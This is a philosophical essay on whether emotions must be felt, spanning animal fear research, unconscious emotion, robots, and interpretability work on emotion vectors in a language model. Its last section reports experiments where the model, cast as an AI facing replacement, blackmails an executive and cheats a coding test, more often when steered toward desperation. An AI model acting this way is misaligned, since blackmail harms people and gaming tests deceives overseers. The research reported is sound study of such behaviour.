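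The carbon dioxide results fit Panksepp's view better. Feinstein and colleagues think the gas acts on sensors that send signals directly to the brainstem, which rats also have, and to other areas that underlie panic. *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* (2020) reports that people who inhale high concentrations of the gas describe feeling paralysed or wanting to flee, while rats freeze or try to escape. In both species, responses vary between individuals. But SM and the twins had an intact cortex, so the brainstem may have triggered a feeling that the cortex produced. To support Panksepp's view, researchers would need evidence that people can still feel fear when the relevant parts of the cortex are not working.

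### Barrett: fear as a construction

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett agrees with LeDoux that there is no emotion without conscious experience, but she gives innate circuits a smaller role. In her theory, the brain constructs an emotion by combining core affect with other ingredients and applying a concept. For example, a woman whose heart pounds as she waits outside her manager's office may be afraid if her brain interprets the situation with the concept of fear, and angry if it uses the concept of anger.

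Barrett therefore doubts that a growling dog is angry. Berridge quotes her answer, "almost certainly no", and her explanation that dogs lack the human concepts that anger requires. By the same argument, the rat's state might be unpleasant and highly aroused, but it would not be fear.

LeDoux shares Barrett's emphasis on interpretation, but he thinks arousal differs according to which survival circuit is active, whereas her theory treats it as more general. If he is right, a person facing a snake and a person dying of thirst are aroused in partly different ways before either interprets the situation.

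Adolphs argues that Barrett and LeDoux both neglect what emotions do. He agrees with Barrett that many brain systems take part in an emotion, but says they work together as a package. According to *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* (2023), cognitive theorists such as Barrett accept that people share defensive circuits with other animals, but deny that particular reactions go reliably with particular emotions. Fanselow's stages fit either view, because freezing at a distant predator and struggling in its jaws could be two phases of one system or two states that people group under one word.

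### How much of the dispute is about words

The disagreements can hide how much these theorists have in common. Their theories are all compatible with the following:

- People share deep circuits for defence with other mammals.
- The amygdala is important for learned reactions to outside threats.
- A brain can begin to respond to a threat before any conscious experience of it.
- People do feel fear, and patients want treatments that change how they feel.

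Most of the dispute between LeDoux and Adolphs disappears if we stop using the word "fear" and speak instead of a *defensive state*, which controls the rat's reactions, and a *frightened feeling*. Adolphs calls the defensive state an emotion and LeDoux does not, but both think it can work without a frightened feeling. Adolphs says that the disagreement may be only semantic. He also notes that his colleague Dean Mobbs uses "fear" freely in models of the kind of behaviour for which LeDoux avoids the word.

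One example is research on tonic immobility, in which a captured animal goes limp or rigid as if dead. According to *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* (2025), the hypothesis that fear causes this reaction is incoherent under LeDoux's definition of fear but makes sense under Fanselow's. LeDoux should have no objection to testing the revised hypothesis that a *defensive state* causes the immobility.

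Other disagreements remain even when the terms are changed. LeDoux and Fanselow disagree about whether one mechanism produces both the defensive state and the frightened feeling. Panksepp and LeDoux disagree about whether deep brain structures can produce the feeling without the cortex. Barrett and Adolphs disagree about whether the defensive state is a single thing. The table applies these views to the rat and to an anxious patient. For Panksepp and Barrett, the last column gives what their theories seem to imply.

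| | Is the frozen rat afraid? | Does it feel anything? | Effect of a drug that calms the defensive circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeDoux | Not in his sense, as far as anyone can tell | Perhaps something simpler than fear | Less avoidance and arousal, but the patient may still feel anxious |
| Fanselow | Yes | The question can stay open | Defence and feeling should both improve |
| Panksepp | Yes | Yes, it feels fear | The feeling should weaken at its source |
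| Adolphs | Yes | The question can stay open | Often useful, but researchers must check how patients feel |
| Barrett | No, because it lacks the concept | Perhaps something unpleasant | Depends on how the drug changes core affect and interpretation |

Berridge's and LeDoux's claims about which animals have feelings are the hardest to test. Berridge accuses LeDoux of a double standard for accepting people's reports of their feelings but demanding proof for animals, when nobody can be certain what another person feels either. LeDoux replies that people have brains with the same basic structure and can report their conscious states in words, whereas the only evidence from an animal is its behaviour, which can also result from unconscious processes. This difference in the evidence justifies being less confident about rats than about people, but it does not justify assuming that rats feel nothing.

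By 2022 LeDoux was saying that some animals probably do have conscious experiences. He uses the psychologist Endel Tulving's distinction between three kinds of consciousness: vague awareness at the fringe of attention, awareness of facts, and awareness of oneself as having a past and a future. A rat might have the first two. But in their 2017 paper, LeDoux and Brown say that an animal without the third kind would not have an emotion, even if it were aware of being in danger.

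This requirement seems too strong. A rat that consciously experienced a threat as terrible would have much of what matters about fear, even if it never thought about its own past or future. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports a similar objection to higher-order theories in general, that they would implausibly deny experience to many animals, perhaps all.

LeDoux's caution about rats also rests on anatomy. He thinks people's higher-order awareness depends on the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the sides of the front of the brain. Other primates have a less developed version of this region, and rats have no equivalent. But he admits that his choice of region is hypothetical, and that a version of his theory could rely on areas nearer the middle of the brain instead. Rats have counterparts of those areas, so in that case their anatomy would no longer be a reason to doubt that they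 can feel.

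## The potential for feeling as the mark of emotion

The potential-for-feeling view allows an emotion to go unfelt for a while, as long as its subject could feel it. It lies between the positions of Adolphs, who calls a rat that has frozen in place afraid whether or not it feels anything, and LeDoux, who calls it afraid only if it does. People who hold the view can say that Martin is angry even though he looks for the anger and does not find it, and still maintain that anger is essentially linked to what it feels like. They can also deny that bacteria have emotions, since bacteria presumably could never feel afraid.

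The view is less good at separating emotion from other kinds of motivation. Arbib and Fellous edited *Who Needs Emotions?* (2005), a collection on emotion in brains and robots that ends with Arbib's chapter *Beware the Passionate Robot*. In a 2004 article, they describe a wide spectrum of feelings, from the motivation that comes with drives such as hunger to emotions such as love, sorrow and anger. They say they have no criterion for deciding whether a robot has feelings, so they study robot emotions by their function. This choice of method does not commit them to the potential-for-feeling view, but their spectrum shows a difficulty for it. If people feel hunger as well as anger, the potential for feeling cannot be what separates the two.

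A defender therefore has to specify *how* an emotion would feel. Kriegel (2008), in *The Reduction of Conscious Emotion*, suggests that every conscious emotion combines pleasure or pain with a "purely emotional" remainder. He thinks jealousy and shame hurt in exactly the same way, just as a cut and a burn involve the same pain with different sensations of touch. The remainder makes jealousy feel different from shame. Hunger might be unpleasant but lack this remainder, in which case it would not count as an emotion. But we can use this test only if we can already tell an emotional remainder from a bodily one, and James thought emotional feelings were bodily.

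### Three versions

Someone who says that an emotion must be capable of being felt may be talking about a particular state, a kind of state or a creature:

- *The same-state version*: a state is an emotion only if its subject would feel that very state under suitable conditions, such as paying attention to it.
- *The kind version*: a state is an emotion only if it belongs to a kind whose normal instances are felt.
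- *The creature version*: a state is an emotion only if the creature that has it is capable of feeling states of that sort.

Each version gives a necessary condition for being an emotion but not a sufficient one, since an itch meets all three. A defender could add a functional condition, such as Frijda's control precedence. Kriegel (2008) goes further than the same-state version, arguing that an unconscious state is anger *because* it would feel like anger if it became conscious.

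The versions can differ about people as well as animals. Suppose a brain injury has left a woman permanently unable to feel anger, but she still retaliates when someone insults her. On the kind version she may be angry, because other people feel states like hers, but on the creature version she is not. Suppose instead that a man who often feels anger has one episode that he could not feel even if he attended to it. On the creature version this episode can still be anger, but on the same-state version it cannot.

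### Four cases

Martin looked for his anger once, in the corridor, and found nothing. On the same-state version, he may still be angry if he would have felt it when he snapped at Helen, or would feel it after a long and honest talk with a friend. On this version, he is not angry if he would not feel it under any suitable conditions. On the kind version, he is angry if his state is of the same kind as ordinary anger. He easily meets the condition of the creature version, because he has presumably felt angry before.

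The thirsty students who poured more drink after being shown hidden happy faces reported no better mood, so their reaction probably fails the same-state version, though a more sensitive questionnaire might detect a feeling. According to Whiting, the faces may instead have changed the students' behaviour directly, without causing any emotion. Whether the reaction passes the kind version depends on whether we class it as pleasure, which people normally feel, or as a slight pull towards a drink, which they may not. The students satisfy the creature version because they can feel pleasure, but a slight positive reaction would still not be joy or any other particular emotion.

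Under the same-state version, the question is whether the freezing rat could feel the state that makes it freeze. LeDoux's theory implies that even a person could not feel the corresponding state, because what a person feels is a later representation of being in danger. An article in Nautilus argues that research on these circuits in animals is relevant to human feelings because the circuits contribute to what people feel, although they work unconsciously. But something can contribute to an experience without being experienced, as the optic nerve contributes to sight without being seen.

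On the kind version, the rat could be afraid even if no rat has ever felt anything, as long as its state belongs to the same kind as human fear. On the creature version, the rat can be afraid only if rats can feel fear.

If a spider woke the sleeping woman who fears spiders, she would feel an episode of fear, not her standing fear. Her standing fear therefore fails the same-state version. It also fails the kind version, unless dispositions and episodes count as the same kind. It passes the creature version, because she can feel fear in the sense that a sleeping pianist can play the piano. This makes the creature version too broad here, and anyone who thinks that dispositions are not emotions would have to limit it to active states.

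Whiting's example of Robert, who is angry all day about a pay rise he did not get, shows why people might confuse a lasting anger with an active episode of anger. Robert feels nothing while he is absorbed in his work. But if he thought about the pay rise several times that day and never got worked up, it would be wrong to say that he had been angry all day. So what Robert would feel helps to settle whether he has a lasting anger, but it does not follow that an active episode of anger could go unfelt.

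The table gives the verdicts, assuming that each state meets any other conditions for being an emotion.

| Could this be an emotion? | Same-state version | Kind version | Creature version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's unacknowledged anger | Only if he would feel it under suitable conditions | Yes, if it belongs with felt anger | Yes |
| A student's reaction to a hidden smile | Probably not | Yes if the kind is pleasure, perhaps not if it is a slight pull | Yes |
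| A rat's state as it freezes | Unknown, but no on LeDoux's theory | Yes, if it belongs with human fear and people normally feel that | Only if rats can feel fear |
| A sleeping woman's fear of spiders | No | No, unless dispositions and episodes form one kind | Yes, unless limited to active states |

### Kriegel's argument by elimination

Kriegel asks what could make an unconscious state anger at one's mother. We can set out his argument in six steps:

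1. Some emotions are unconscious.
2. Something must make an unconscious anger an emotion rather than a memory, and anger rather than disappointment.
3. This cannot be how the state feels, because it has no feeling.
4. It cannot be the state's causes and effects, because these differ from those of conscious anger.
5. It cannot be what the state represents, unless consciousness comes in again, because representation itself depends on consciousness.
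6. The remaining candidate is how the state would feel if it were conscious.

It follows that a world without consciousness could have no emotions. The unconscious aliens that Adolphs imagines might discover human emotions but could not have any themselves.

A feeling theorist would reject the first step. Kriegel credits Freud with showing that any emotion can occur unconsciously, although Freud allowed only the "potential beginning" of an emotion in the unconscious. The second step is easier to accept, and functional theorists can agree with it.

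Kriegel gives two reasons for the fourth step. Conscious and unconscious anger have different causes, because something must make the conscious anger conscious and something may be holding the unconscious anger back. Their effects must differ too, or consciousness would make no difference to what people do. He adds that psychotherapy depends on such differences. For example, anxiety that stays unconscious for too long may lead to panic attacks, whereas conscious anxiety will not.

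These differences are real, but a functional theorist can accept them, because two states can both be anger without having all the same causes and effects. One angry man may shout while another goes quiet, yet both may be ready to retaliate, and so may Martin. To defend the fourth step, Kriegel would have to show that conscious and unconscious anger differ in the causes and effects that determine whether a state is anger.

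The fourth step also makes the conclusion harder to believe. If becoming conscious changes a state's causes and effects so much, we need a reason to think that it would still be the same state. Perhaps Martin's unconscious state would turn into anger only when he became conscious of it.

In the fifth step, Kriegel considers the objection that anger and disappointment can represent the same thing, such as one's mother. He replies that anger might represent her as angering and disappointment might represent her as disappointing. He therefore treats representation as a more plausible candidate than causes and effects. But he suggests that nothing can represent anything without some connection to consciousness. This step depends on arguments he cites from the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn.

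Kriegel also has to rule out every other plausible candidate, and Lemaire (2022) offers another in *The intentionality of emotions and the possibility of unconscious emotions*. He distinguishes attending to an object from processing it more richly, which he calls salience, and argues that an unconscious emotion can make an object salient. Martin's brain might process Helen's voice and name more thoroughly than anyone else's, even though he is not attending to her. That would explain how his anger is about Helen without appealing to what he could feel. But admiration could also make her salient, so Lemaire's account would need a further condition to explain why Martin's emotion is anger.

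Kriegel says that his argument is a sketch and does not settle the matter. He also suggests that when a therapist says a patient is unconsciously angry with her mother, the therapist means that the patient will come to feel the anger she already has if the therapy goes well. This is a natural way to describe successful therapy, but the therapist had judged that the patient was angry before the patient felt any anger, presumably from what she said and did. A functional theorist can treat the later feeling as evidence that the therapist was right.

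### Searle's connection principle

In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) defends a more general claim, which he calls the Connection Principle, that an unconscious intentional state must be accessible to consciousness in principle. Intentional states are states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires. He was arguing against cognitive scientists who explain vision and language by unconscious rules that no one could ever become conscious of.

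González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, explains Searle's distinction between shallow and deep unconscious mental states. A sleeping woman's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is shallow unconscious, because she could become conscious of it. The rules of grammar that some linguists attribute to speakers would be deep unconscious, because speakers could learn about them from a linguist but could not find them by introspection. Searle accepts that there are shallow unconscious mental states but denies that there are any deep ones.

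His argument depends on "aspectual shape", the fact that a mental state represents things in one way rather than another. Martin may resent Helen as the colleague who got his project and be grateful to her as the woman who once drove him to hospital. Both attitudes are about the same person, but they represent her differently.

Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, reconstructs the argument as follows. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape, which facts about neurons and behaviour cannot fully account for. But an unconscious state consists only of brain activity while it is unconscious, so it must get its aspectual shape from a relation to something else. Searle thinks the only plausible relation is that the state could become a conscious thought or experience.

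Ludwig objects to Searle's claim that brain activity is not enough to give a state an aspectual shape. Searle may mean only that facts about the brain do not logically guarantee an aspectual shape. In that case, brain activity could still cause one, and an unconscious state would not need a connection to consciousness. If Searle means that brain activity can never cause an aspectual shape, then conscious states could not get theirs from the brain either, and Searle believes that they do. He could reply that only the brain activity behind unconscious states is unable to cause one, but that would assume what he is trying to prove.

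Ludwig nevertheless believes the principle is true. He thinks a better argument would begin by asking what makes an unconscious state belong to one person rather than another.

Other critics doubt that a merely possible experience could give a state its aspectual shape. Schröder (1995), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, argues that potential consciousness does not preserve aspectual shape the way actual consciousness does. *Consciousness and the first person* (2007) traces Searle's argument to the assumption that subjectivity implies consciousness, so that only conscious states have a point of view of their own. Anyone who thinks an unconscious state can represent Helen as a rival will reject that assumption.

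González-Castán asks whether an unconscious state becomes a conscious one or only causes it. If it only causes one, there seems to be no more reason to call it mental than to call a seed an unconscious tree because it can produce a tree. He compares "unconscious" with "false" in "false diamond", since a false diamond is not a kind of diamond. Searle needs "unconscious" to work like "red" in "red T-shirt", which does describe a kind of T-shirt. But when he describes an unconscious mental state as only brain activity that can cause conscious states, the word seems to work like "false".

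Whether the same-state version applies to Martin depends on the same question. If his present state would merely cause a new state of felt anger, he could not come to feel the present state itself, so it would fail the test.

Even if Searle's principle is true, it provides limited support for a view about emotion in particular. It applies to beliefs and desires as much as to fear, so accessibility to consciousness could not distinguish emotions from other mental states. It also does not specify how a state would have to feel, and it may not apply to moods if moods are not about anything. Kriegel questions this exception, citing William Seager's view that depression makes everything a person thinks about seem dull and worthless.

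The principle also applies to the rat. Searle recommends replacing deep unconscious rules with two explanations, one of how the brain produces a pattern of behaviour and one of what the pattern does for the organism. If the rat could never become conscious of the state that makes it freeze, then on this approach there is no unconscious fear, only an amygdala that causes the freezing and a benefit to the rat, which freezing protects. LeDoux's term "defensive survival circuit" fits this account well.

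### Trivial or untestable

The potential-for-feeling view is not informative until we know what it means to say that a state "could" be felt. González-Castán reports that Searle counts a state as able to cause conscious thoughts even if repression or brain damage stops it from ever doing so. But if we may disregard an injury, it is unclear why we may not also imagine a new connection in the brain. Suppose a surgeon could connect the part of the brain that controls blood pressure to the parts that produce feelings, so that people felt their blood pressure. It would be strange to conclude that blood pressure control had been a mental process all along. If "could" is read this broadly, almost any brain state could be felt, so the condition would exclude almost none of them.

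On a very strict reading, a person has an emotion only if they would feel it as soon as they stopped and paid attention. Martin does not meet this requirement. The view would then differ from the feeling theory only in allowing for emotions that people are too distracted to feel.

A useful reading has to fall between these. One could require that the person be awake and attentive, with plenty of time and no motive to deny the emotion, and that nothing change the state itself. The conditions should be fixed in advance. Otherwise, whenever someone failed to feel the supposed emotion, a defender could say that the conditions had not been right.

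The requirement that nothing change the state is the hardest to check, because an attempt to reveal an emotion may create one. If a friend spends a week telling Martin that he must be furious with Helen, Martin may well become furious. Researchers could make the same suggestion to people who have been snapping at a colleague and to people who have not. If suggestion alone creates the anger, both groups should come to feel it. If it reveals anger that was already there, the first group should feel it more, and those who had snapped most should feel it most strongly. The second result would support the same-state version but not prove it, because the people who had been snapping might have judged unconsciously that their colleague had wronged them, and become angry only when they became aware of that judgement.

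The creature version is easier to test in people, because nearly everyone can report having felt anger at some time. In rats, it is as hard to test as any other claim about animal consciousness. It also does not settle whether a particular state of Martin's is anger, so it needs a separate account of what makes two states of the same sort.

### What a possible feeling explains

Suppose Martin would have felt angry if he had spent Wednesday evening with a therapist. He stayed home instead, and on Thursday he slammed a door. What he would have felt on Wednesday did not make him slam it, so a merely possible feeling seems to explain nothing about what he did.

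A defender can reply that not everything in a definition has to be a cause. A burn from the sun and a burn from a lamp may hurt and heal in the same way, but only the first is sunburn. Likewise, the potential for feeling might determine whether Martin's state counts as anger without helping to move the door. This reply is coherent, but a defender who makes it concedes that the condition isn't needed to explain Martin's behaviour.

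Another reply is that the potential has some basis in Martin's brain, and that the same basis may make him slam doors. Similarly, the structure of salt explains both why it would dissolve in water and why it forms cubes when dry. The potential for feeling then belongs in the explanation of his behavior, since it comes from the state that produces that behavior.

Searle would struggle to use this reply. Martin rejects Helen's proposals but is polite to everyone else, so a psychological explanation of his behaviour has to include how he represents her. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that Searle cannot allow for unconscious mental causes of this kind, because he denies that objective phenomena, such as brain activity, have aspectual shape. *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) similarly concludes that unconscious states,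 as Searle describes them, lack the aspectual shape they would need to play a part in psychological explanation. Searle can therefore say that Martin's brain makes him slam the door, but cannot easily say that his resentment does.

Kriegel faces a related problem, since something about Martin now must explain why he would feel anger, and not disappointment or hunger, if his state became conscious. It might be his readiness to retaliate, or a mechanism in his brain. Whatever it is, it exists now and affects what he does, so it seems a better candidate for what makes him angry than a feeling he does not have. Whiting mentions a view on which emotions resemble cuts and bruises. A bruise may hurt, but it would still be a bruise if it were painless. If anger is like this, feeling usually accompanies it but does not help to make it anger. Whiting rejects the comparison for conscious emotions because,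 when he examines his own, he finds no gap between an emotion and how it feels. Someone who believes in unfelt emotions has to accept such a gap, and so cannot reject the comparison for the same reason.

A defender can answer that unfelt anger does not have all the effects of felt anger, and this is probably true. For example, a man who feels angry can decide to apologise or go for a walk. But those extra effects cannot be what makes the unfelt state anger, because the unfelt state does not have them.

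Feeling may instead belong in the definition because people care about it. Kriegel thinks that a life without conscious emotions would not be worth living, and that we care about emotions because they are pleasant or painful. A definition that left out feeling might therefore help predict behaviour but miss what makes emotions matter to the people who have them. This is a good reason to give feeling a special place in the concept of emotion, but it supports the feeling theory more directly than the potential-for-feeling view, because an unfelt grief is not yet painful, even if it would hurt once felt.

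### How to draw the kinds

The kind version avoids some of these problems because it requires that Martin's present state belong to a kind that people normally feel, rather than that Martin could feel it himself. Whether it counts as an emotion then depends on how we divide states into kinds.

Kriegel compares water and jade to discuss whether mental states reduce to brain states, but the comparison also helps here. All water is H₂O, whereas "jade" is a name for two minerals with different chemical structures. If felt and unfelt anger come from the same mechanism, they are like two samples of water, and it makes sense to classify them together. If they come from different mechanisms, "anger" may be a name like "jade". We learn little about one jade mineral by discovering how the other forms, and similarly, the fact that people feel one sort of anger would be a weak reason to call the other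 an emotion.

For fear, the choice depends partly on the dispute between LeDoux and Fanselow. If Fanselow is right that one generator produces both defence and feeling, a rat's defensive state and a frightened person's may belong to one kind. If LeDoux is right that the two come from different systems, a defensive state might belong to a kind that no one feels, even when it occurs in a person. The kind version cannot settle the dispute, because applying it to the rat requires knowing which of them is right.

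"Normal" is also ambiguous. If it means "most common", the verdict depends on which instances we count. Mice and rats are so numerous that, if they feel nothing, most defensive states in mammals may be unfelt. Human fear would then belong to a kind whose normal instances are unfelt. If "normal" means "working as it should", a defender has to show that producing a feeling is part of what a defensive state is for. Freezing can protect a rat from a predator whether or not the rat feels afraid. Counting only human instances would avoid both problems, but then whether a rat is afraid would depend on what happens in people.

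## Robots and language models

People and rats share defensive circuits, which is some reason to class a rat's state with human fear. Robots lack these circuits, so Arbib and Fellous, in *Emotions* (2004), look for a description of emotion that does not depend on what an agent is made of. They distinguish two uses of emotion and define neither in terms of feeling. The first is communication. A scream, for example, carries almost no information about the danger but gets everyone's attention. The second is organising the agent's own behaviour by changing what it attends to, learns and does. The two uses evolved together in animals, but engineers can build one without the other.

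Arbib and Fellous begin their account of the second use with a cat that has caught a mouse and has to flee. The cat commits to fleeing before it decides whether to drop the mouse or climb a tree. A robot could likewise choose a broad mode and then a strategy within it. Arbib and Fellous compare motivation to the biases that favour one group of strategies over another, and emotion to the way these biases interact with slower and subtler computation. Committing early saves time but can rule out the best strategy, which is one way an emotion can do harm. A robot that worked alone in a mine could have emotions in this sense without a face or a voice.

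### Kismet's face

Arbib and Fellous's example of expression is Kismet, a robot with movable ears, eyes and mouth that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT. Hamilton (2014), in *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions*, explains how it works. Kismet has three drives: for toys, for company and for rest. Suppose someone holds up an Elmo puppet:

1. Kismet registers the puppet's size, colour and movement and classifies it as a toy.
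2. It classes the toy as desired, undesired or threatening, depending partly on which drive is active.
3. It rates the toy on three scales: how arousing it is, how pleasant it is, and whether to approach or withdraw.
4. The ratings together trigger an "emotive state". This is happiness if Kismet wants to play, disgust if it needs rest, and fear if the puppet is crowding its cameras.
5. Its face, voice and posture change to match.

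People usually back away when the robot Kismet looks frightened, so the expression removes the threat. Unlike a doll's smile, Kismet's expression reflects a real internal state, since it can respond to the same puppet with three different expressions depending on that state. But the state has its effects mostly by influencing other people.

Hamilton argues that the robot Kismet has emotions, though no feelings, because it appraises events in relation to its needs and the appraisal prepares it to act. Searle would object that a computer model of a rainstorm does not get anyone wet. Hamilton replies that neurons are mechanisms too. This answers the objection that a robot is only a mechanism, but not the one about rain. A better reply is that simulating some things reproduces them, as when a simulated calculator really adds. Emotions are like addition in this respect if they are defined by what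 they do, but may be like rain if they are defined by how they feel. We therefore cannot use Searle's comparison to decide between the functional account and the feeling theory.

Even on a functional account of emotion, the names given to Kismet's states need to be justified. In his 2002 paper, Scheutz criticises Breazeal for writing that a robot has "several emotion processes" without further argument. He thinks anyone who makes such a claim should explain what kind of state it is, why the name fits, how it differs from other states with the same name, how the programmer implemented it, and why that implementation produces a state of that kind. The name "disgust" would be hard to justify for Kismet. A person disgusted by spoiled food wants to get rid of it, whereas Kismet is "disgusted" by a toy because it needs a rest, which is closer to being tired of a game.

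Scheutz also distrusts programs that are merely "inspired by" psychological theories. One researcher, Reilly, reviewed the psychology of emotion and then departed from it to give artists more control over their animated characters. This is sensible in animation, but the theory no longer supports a claim that the characters have emotions, and audiences finding them believable doesn't support it either.

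### Ortony and colleagues on robots

Ortony and colleagues hold that there is no emotion without feeling, but they "finesse" the question of whether robots can feel and discuss only what affect would do for a robot. They think that, as in people, affect would reduce many different events to a few good or bad states, which would adjust what the robot attended to and did next. A slightly positive resting state would also make an idle robot explore its surroundings.

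Researchers can consistently study the uses of affect without deciding who feels it. But "Affect and Proto-Affect in Effective Functioning" also tells designers to consider the consequences of a robot's "primitive emotions", which is a problem because primitive emotions are feelings in its model. The paper admits that nobody knows how to give an artefact the experience of being aware of its body. By its own definitions, then, nobody knows how to build a robot with even a primitive emotion. Engineers can build proto-affect, which requires no feeling, and can add expectations, plans and self-monitoring.

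One example Ortony and colleagues use is HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, which says "I'm afraid, Dave". They place HAL at the reflective level if it said this after considering its own state. Their theory still implies that HAL was afraid only if it felt something.

Ortony and colleagues could avoid the difficulty by taking literally their description of feelings as read-outs of the body's condition. A robot can read out its battery level and motor temperature. But a feeling theorist would reply that a read-out need not feel like anything, and Ortony and colleagues seem to agree, since they think nobody can build the experience.

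### Emotion concepts in Claude

A language model has no motors to monitor, but it uses emotional language far more fluently than any of these robots. Sofroniew and colleagues examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a leading model, to find out what produced this language.

The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. In every story a character had the emotion, but the model was told not to name it. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on each story as a long list of numbers and averaged the lists for each emotion. They subtracted the average for all the emotions from each of these to isolate the pattern distinctive of, say, desperation. They also removed patterns that varied in emotionally neutral conversations, and they call the result an emotion vector.

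The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the cheerful message was otherwise identical.

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity as it works, or subtracting it. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI system with access to a company's emails. Alex learns that a new system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model here because the finished one too often identified the scenario as a test. In another scenario, the model has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible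 without cheating. It can cheat by using a formula that happens to work for the lists used to test the program.

| How often the model did this | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" | Less "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailed the executive | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheated on the list task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The effects depended on the emotion and its strength. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend only on whether the emotion was positive or negative. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts.

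Steering changed the model's preferences too. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity a score like a chess rating. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Steering the model toward "blissful" while it read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering it toward "hostile" lowered the score by 303.

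When added desperation made the model cheat, its written reasoning could still look calm. Someone reading the transcript would have had little reason to suspect desperation, just as Martin's friend would have had little reason to suspect anger if Martin hadn't slammed any doors.

Sofroniew and colleagues define "functional emotions" as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and produced by abstract representations of emotion concepts. This differs from a functional account of emotion because the term refers to a pattern of behaviour, whereas Adolphs uses "emotion" for the state that controls the behaviour. The definition also presupposes human emotion, so it could not explain what makes a person's fear an emotion, and it would not apply to a rat, whose behaviour is not modelled on ours. A model could therefore have functional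 emotions in this sense and still lack emotions on every functional account.

Some of the resemblance to people is also unsurprising, because the model learned from human writing. The main differences among the vectors match human ratings of how pleasant and how arousing the emotions are, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.66, but the researchers expect that a much simpler program analysing the emotion words alone might find a similar structure. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such findings can teach us anything about emotion in brains. The steering results are harder to explain as a product of word meanings, because a map of those meanings would not by itself make a model cheat.

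### Changing the output or changing the process

Goldenberg and Gross think an emotion must both interpret a situation flexibly and reorganise how the agent deals with it. They think the model partly meets the first requirement, but they are concerned that its emotion vectors are too consistent. Studies of the human brain have not found one reliable pattern of activity for each emotion, so they infer that a single fear vector looks more like the learned meaning of a word than like fear.

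This is the weaker part of their case. The researchers obtained each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, and an average is a single pattern however much the instances differ. It is also unclear why consistency should count against emotion. If neuroscientists found one circuit that produced fear in every mouse, few would conclude that mice are never afraid.

Goldenberg and Gross's argument about reorganisation is stronger. In a frightened person, the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation last as long as the episode does. They object that a language model's computation has the same structure for each piece of text it produces. They argue that an emotion vector changes the output only in the way any other feature of the context does.

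Fixed structure does not settle the matter. Fear changes the activity in a person's brain within seconds without rewiring it, and the activity in a language model can change too. The model uses a mechanism, also called attention, to draw on earlier parts of the text, and an active vector might affect what it draws on. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test this, so their results neither establish nor rule out a narrowing of attention. They do provide some evidence of a change in motivation, since the model preferred different activities and resorted to blackmail, which goes beyond a change in tone.

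Goldenberg and Gross could press further on a limitation of the steering experiments. The researchers kept the vector switched on throughout the task, so they supplied the persistence themselves. When they only observed the model, they saw something like an episode, in which activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the program failed one test after another and fell once the cheat had worked. But the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

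The researchers also looked for a pattern that would track a character's lasting emotion even while the character talked about something else. They found one that did well on dialogues they had written for the purpose. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with almost no emotional content, so it was probably tracking quirks of the dialogues.

They reply that persistence may be the wrong thing to expect. A brain has to keep a state going or lose it, but a language model can reconstruct the state from the earlier text whenever it is needed. This is a reasonable defence, since on a functional account the state's influence has to last, but it doesn't matter how the system manages it. To test this, one could let a model fail repeatedly at one task, give it an unrelated one, and see whether it takes more risks than a model that had succeeded. If it did, and subtracting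 "desperate" during the second task removed the difference, the model would have a state that outlasted its cause and affected other things.

Goldenberg and Gross do not require a body or a brain for emotion. They think a crowd under threat can have a collective fear, because its members' attention narrows and its decisions speed up together. They say they would credit a language model with emotions if someone showed lasting changes of this sort across several of its processes.

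### Whose desperation?

A novelist can describe a character's terror in detail without feeling afraid. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that the Anthropic results concern emotion *concepts* and that representing a concept is not having the emotion. The model uses the same vectors for its own character, the user and people in stories. It represents the present speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, but it does so in the same way when neither speaker is an AI.

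Zare adds that steering cannot remove this doubt. Human writing often describes how frightened or desperate people behave. A model that has learned to predict such writing will use its concept of desperation to do so, and strengthening that concept will make the model write what a desperate character would write.

Sofroniew and colleagues answer that this cannot be "just" role-play, because playing the part of an assistant is how the model does its work. This is somewhat convincing. If a company gave a model like Alex access to its email, a blackmail threat from the model would reach a real person, unlike a threat made by a character in a novel. The model's representation of a desperate character would then have caused a real action, as a person's desperation does. But the action may still have come from an accurate idea of what desperate agents do, with nothing at stake for the model.

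Zare therefore asks for evidence that the states track the system's own history and circumstances. One of Anthropic's observations comes close to providing it. During a long programming session, the model noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) and still had tasks to finish, and "desperate" became more active. The token budget was a real limit on what the model could do, but the model may have reacted as it would to any story about someone running out of time.

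Zare thinks an agent has something at stake only if a variable affects the agent's ability to continue and the agent cannot ignore it. A low battery stops a robot regardless of what anyone writes, whereas a language model can write that a battery is low and contradict that in the next sentence. By this standard, a simple robot that regulates its own energy could have grounded affect that a far more intelligent language model lacks.

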